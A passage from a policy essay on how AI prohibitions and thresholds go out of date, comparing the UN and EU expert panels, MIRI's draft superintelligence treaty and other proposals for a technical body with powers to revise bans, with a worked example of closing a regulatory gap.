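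An index would still need review, but reviewers would be checking whether the rate of growth had changed, which is usually less urgent than replacing a number that goes further out of date every month.

### Why many rules have more time

A better model does not necessarily make a rule obsolete. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes depends on what an image shows and whether the person in it consented, and neither test changes as image generators improve. The Commission's first review of Article 5 found little reason to extend the list of banned uses beyond sexual deepfakes, but this is only modest evidence that bans on uses last, since nobody had yet enforced them.

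The effects of AI can also arrive much later than the capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Such slow adoption gives regulators time to see what goes wrong before a practice becomes common.

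They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced. If that gap persists, the tests that show the fastest progress will make most rules seem to go out of date faster than they do.

This argument is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy insurers before it relies on an AI system, but a criminal can start using one the same day. Once safeguards fail or a comparable open-weight model appears, a $50 attack requires hardly any organisational change. Even so, harm has not always followed immediately. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.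 However, the second poll took place about two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it cannot show what effect models that capable will have.

The same reasoning suggests that government agencies, as organisations, will also be slow to adapt. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, regulators have some extra time. But Kapoor and colleagues also accept that existing institutions need serious reform, so their view is not a good reason to keep an 18-month procedure.

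The leading companies also disagree about the pace. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

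Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, then gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts may not contradict each other, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before, and he may have had newer models in mind. But regulators who wanted to base a timetable on the pace of research would have to choose between METR's estimate for one company and Google's reports about itself, which have no common measure.

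### Which rules need frequent revision

Tests of dangerous capabilities need replacing most often, probably every few months, because a leading model can pass a new test the first time anyone runs it. Naming such a test in a treaty or statute therefore makes little sense. The law can instead describe the dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and leave the choice of test to guidance that officials can replace without a vote.

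Numerical thresholds need review about once a year, and the procedure has to be short enough that the revised threshold is still right when it takes effect. An index can handle predictable changes. Limits on chips, such as those on total processing performance, need faster action when a manufacturer designs a product to fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20. The redesign then determines when the limit stops working, rather than the general growth of computing.

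Bans on uses can usually go several years between full reviews, provided that someone can reopen them when a new harm appears. Fixed review dates are a poor substitute for that power. The Commission missed its first yearly deadline, in August 2025, but even a report delivered on time would have come too early to cover the Grok scandal, which broke five months later.

Duties that refer to current practice need the least revision. One example is the EU's requirement of state-of-the-art safeguards against sexual deepfakes, although it leaves companies less certain about how to comply. A duty to report serious incidents should also last well, because it applies as easily to a 2030 model as to a 2026 one. Such reports could also shorten the detection stage for numbers and tests that go out of date quickly.

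## Should AI prohibitions have a standing technical body with power to revise them?

AI prohibitions should probably have a standing body of technical experts with narrow powers to revise them. The body could tighten a prohibition's numerical limits and rule on how the prohibition applies to new methods, but governments or legislatures should still decide whether to add or relax a ban. No existing AI panel has even these narrow powers. The UN's panel writes reports and the EU's can issue alerts, but neither can change a rule.

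### Two panels that advise

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, has no power to revise prohibitions, and the UN has no list of banned AI practices for it to revise. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs if they see a need. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

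The EU's scientific panel has a little more influence, because it advises the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

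*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, to approve an alert. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once it has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to take any measures. It may close the alert without acting. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

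An alert from the scientific panel can still close a gap for one model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that if a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^25 operations, an alert could lead the Commission to designate it as a systemic risk, which would impose extra duties. The threshold would not change, so the next such model would need its own alert. The panel has no comparable power over the practices banned in Article 5.

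Both panels took a long time to set up. The Commission adopted the EU panel's rules on 7 March 2025 and announced its members on 1 June 2026, nearly 15 months later. UN member states decided to create their panel in September 2024, and its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. That took nearly 17 months, even though the panel cannot bind anyone. If governments want experts to respond quickly to gaps, they need to appoint them before the gaps appear.

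### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the UN panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

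Guterres also said that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN panel could supply evidence for this, but its present terms do not allow it to set or revise the baselines. Governments would have to change those terms or create another body. They could do so in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when they may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

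### A draft that delegates much more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

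The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, runs the system under an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China.

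| Change | Who makes it | Political check |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to training limits, the chip cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research | Director-General, immediately | Lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| Ordinary change to limits and technical definitions | Technical body | Any Council member can veto it |
| Exemption for an activity considered safe | Technical body | Any Council member can veto it |
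| Amendment to the treaty's articles | Executive Council | Every Council member must agree |

The draft is unclear about whether ordinary changes need approval or can only be vetoed. In one article the technical body "proposes" them, and in another it "may change" definitions subject to a veto. If a Council member doesn't respond, the change would stand under a veto rule but fail under an approval rule. The text is clearer about urgent changes, which end after 30 days without a response.

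Two other provisions in the draft treaty would prevent some gaps from opening. Under the first, training runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so any method invented later is forbidden until the technical body adds it. Under the second, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to aim at superintelligence, whatever the developer says, so nobody has to prove the developer's purpose.

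### Other proposals from 2025

Several other proposals would give an international body power over development itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop models above 10^24 operations. Another plan would reserve development above 10^23 operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. A third would set limits by risk instead of operations, and would ban development above a higher risk level until adequate safety measures exist.

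The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed, asked governments to agree on enforceable international bans by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December. The campaign gives examples, such as banning AI control over nuclear launches, but leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Segerie, one of its lead organisers, says the exact wording must come from a dedicated negotiation.

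A companion article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes how definitions could become more precise. Policymakers, regulators and experts would mark some behaviour as clearly acceptable and some as clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area. The article also suggests that the agreement could be a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves details to later agreements, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone.

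Somebody would still have to rule on hard cases. The article's suggested test for "power-seeking" is roughly whether an action leaves an AI system much better able to achieve goals in the future. For example, an AI agent that installs a useful program might meet that test.

### The case for delegation

Under the yearly treaty timetable, a gap stays open for 18 months on average. A permanent body could decide in weeks, and it could begin without waiting for a government to make a proposal. In the Novichok case, that wait lasted seven months.

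The numbers in AI rules are also unusually uncertain. Scher and colleagues describe many of their figures as guesses that need further study. If drafters expect a limit to be wrong, requiring a new treaty negotiation to correct it makes little sense.

Experts with a narrow mandate would also have less to bargain with. A technical body with no responsibility for trade could not have suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with China, although the governments that appointed its members might still have pressured them.

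### The case against, and the replies

Governments may refuse to be bound by rules they did not approve. The usual reply is that they consented in advance when they joined the treaty, but this argument is weak for the MIRI draft because the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while the other parties could only make recommendations. A country that objected could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If evidence then emerged that it was trying to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could take military action against it.

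Supporters can address the consent problem by limiting the delegated power, but a narrow power will miss some gaps, as the Montreal Protocol's did with HFCs. Giving every government a veto would solve the consent problem but paralyze the body, as happened with the Wassenaar Arrangement.

A second objection is that the experts may depend on the companies they assess. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to the most advanced work probably numbers in the hundreds. A regulator has few other places to find people with comparable experience. The UN panel requires its members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it includes people from the private sector and allows two members from the same organisation.

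The EU panel has stricter rules on independence. Its members cannot work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. But the ban on such work covers only the two-year term, so a member could assess a company and join it once the term ends. The panel also depends on the AI Office for confidential information. It pays members only for tasks that the Office requests, so an expert who spends weeks preparing an unrequested alert appears to do so unpaid.

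Supporters correctly reply that ministers and legislators also rely on companies for information, usually with less ability to question it. Giving the body's members a public salary and the power to demand documents would help. But a government can ignore an adviser who has become too close to industry. If that person could revise the prohibitions, the government would have to follow their decisions until it could overturn them.

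The third objection is that a ban expresses a political judgement about how much risk people should accept and what they should give up to avoid it. The MIRI draft uses 10^24 as the threshold for a general ban, while another plan uses it as the starting point for an international consortium's work. More evidence about computing power would not settle which is right.

Defenders of delegation can answer much of the objection, though not all of it, by separating the two questions. Governments would decide which harms to ban, and experts would decide whether a new method produces one of them. But the MIRI draft, for instance, lets the technical body exempt medical technology if the Director-General considers it safe. Deciding what is safe enough involves weighing the benefits to patients against the risks to everyone else, and governments were supposed to keep that kind of choice.

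Frequent changes to the rules make it hard to plan, as traders found with the contraband lists of the First World War. A training run can take months, and under the MIRI draft the Director-General could lower the limit halfway through one. The technical body could also redefine a researcher's field as prohibited research.

The technical body could reduce this problem by announcing changes on fixed dates and applying them only to training runs that start later. But developers would then have a reason to start large runs early, as Chinese companies stockpiled memory chips before the American restrictions. A sensible compromise would exempt runs in progress from routine changes but allow the body to pause them in an emergency.

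### One gap under three designs

Suppose a treaty bans training any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The treaty requires developers to have a model tested for this ability if they train it with more than 10^25 operations. One company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, so it doesn't need a test. The model cannot break into such a network by itself.

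The company then sells software that runs 500 copies of the model at once and shares each copy's findings with the others, and together the copies can break in. The company has not trained a banned model, because the treaty covers training and does not mention combining finished models. A researcher publishes proof on the day of the first sale, so detection is immediate.

In the first design, an expert panel advises and governments vote. Suppose the panel takes three months to study the software and recommend that the treaty cover groups of models. If a government then proposes the change immediately, the yearly timetable adds 12 to 24 months. The ban begins to cover the software 15 to 27 months after the first sale, or 21 on average.

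This design lets governments write exactly the rule they want, which will usually make them more willing to enforce it. It fails if no government makes a proposal or if one government blocks it. Even a successful vote may come after comparable open-weight models are available.

The second design lets experts lower the testing threshold within fixed bounds, from 10^25 operations to as little as 10^24. Suppose they spend a month studying the case and a month hearing comments, then give developers a month's notice. After three months the threshold is 3 × 10^24, and it applies to models already on sale. The company has to submit its model for testing, but the model passes because the test examines one copy at a time.

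The experts acted quickly, but the gap is still open, and developers of harmless models now have to pay for tests too. The experts' power would be more useful if better training methods had made smaller models dangerous. Even then, if the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the experts would use up their tenfold margin in about 25 months, and governments would have to vote on new bounds.

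In the third design, the treaty instead bans making or supplying any AI system with the dangerous ability, however the developer achieves it. Experts can issue interpretations that bind all the parties. Suppose they hear arguments for a month, then spend another month writing a decision that copies of a model working together count as one system. The ban then covers the software about two months after the first sale.

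| Design | What happens in this case | Time from first sale | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel and political vote | Governments extend the ban to groups of models | 15 to 27 months | Nobody proposes the change, or a government blocks it |
| Experts tighten a number | The threshold falls, but the software stays legal | Gap still open | The number is not what caused the gap |
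| Broad ban with binding interpretations | Experts rule that the ban covers the software | About 2 months | The ruling goes beyond what the words can support |

The third design works best here because the gap came from narrow wording. A general ban avoids that problem, as it did with Novichok agents. But interpretation has limits, as the Commission found with nudification apps. If the company argued that choosing a target counts as human help, the experts would have to decide how much help is enough, and their answer might look more like a new rule than an interpretation.

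The timelines in the last two designs also assume that experts can agree within weeks. The Stockholm Convention's committee took nine years to adopt a risk profile for one group of chemicals. A treaty would need to set a deadline for the experts and a fallback if they miss it, such as letting any government take the question directly to a vote.

Experts could also use these powers in sequence. They could first consider whether the existing ban covers a new method, then tighten a numerical limit if that would help, and refer the matter to governments only if the treaty needed new wording. For the invented gap, this would mean a ruling in two months rather than a vote in 21 months. The first design would still be necessary for harms that no existing ban describes.

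### Safeguards

Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit. Their main protection against this is the 30-day limit on urgent changes. Thirty days is reasonable for a two-government council that can meet at any time. A treaty on the yearly timetable would need temporary rules lasting up to 24 months, because some would otherwise expire before a permanent rule could replace them. Letting governments vote in writing between meetings would make a much shorter limit practical.

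It also matters what happens if governments do nothing. In the MIRI draft, an urgent restriction ends unless the whole Council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it by withholding approval. Requiring a majority to confirm a temporary rule would remove that veto, except in a council of two, where a majority is both members. Keeping a rule until governments reject it leaves more power with the experts. Temporary rules can last a long time either way, as the American ban on fentanyl-related substances did for seven years.

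The body should publish its reasons, including the evidence and any disagreement among its members. The EU panel must already publish its opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and strategic information. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a gap can teach others how to exploit it, as governments feared with Novichok agents. The body could publish the rule and a general explanation immediately, and give the technical details only to governments and to whoever hears an appeal.

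People who did not make a decision should hear appeals against it. Under the MIRI draft, researchers can ask the technical body to reconsider what research it restricts, but only governments can take a dispute to the Executive Council. The Council is hardly independent, since it appoints the Director-General and can veto the body's decisions. A separate panel of lawyers and technical experts could hear appeals from both companies and governments. An emergency restriction should normally stay in force during an appeal, since a company could otherwise keep a gap open by filing one. The panel would need to rule quickly, perhaps within 60 days, to be fair to companies with a good case.

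Loosening a rule should require a political vote. Companies have more to gain from pressing experts for exemptions than members of the public do from opposing them, and a mistaken exemption may be impossible to reverse once a developer releases a model's weights. The MIRI draft only partly follows this principle. Its commentary says that relaxing the limits requires the Council's agreement, but the text lets the technical body authorise training runs above 10^24 operations for activities it considers safe, unless a Council member vetoes this.

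Experts who can tighten rules but not relax them may leave their own mistakes in place, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did for four years with its intrusion software controls. Automatic expiry is the best remedy, because a useless restriction will end without a vote to loosen the rules. Governments that want to keep it would have to re-examine the evidence and publicly support renewing it.
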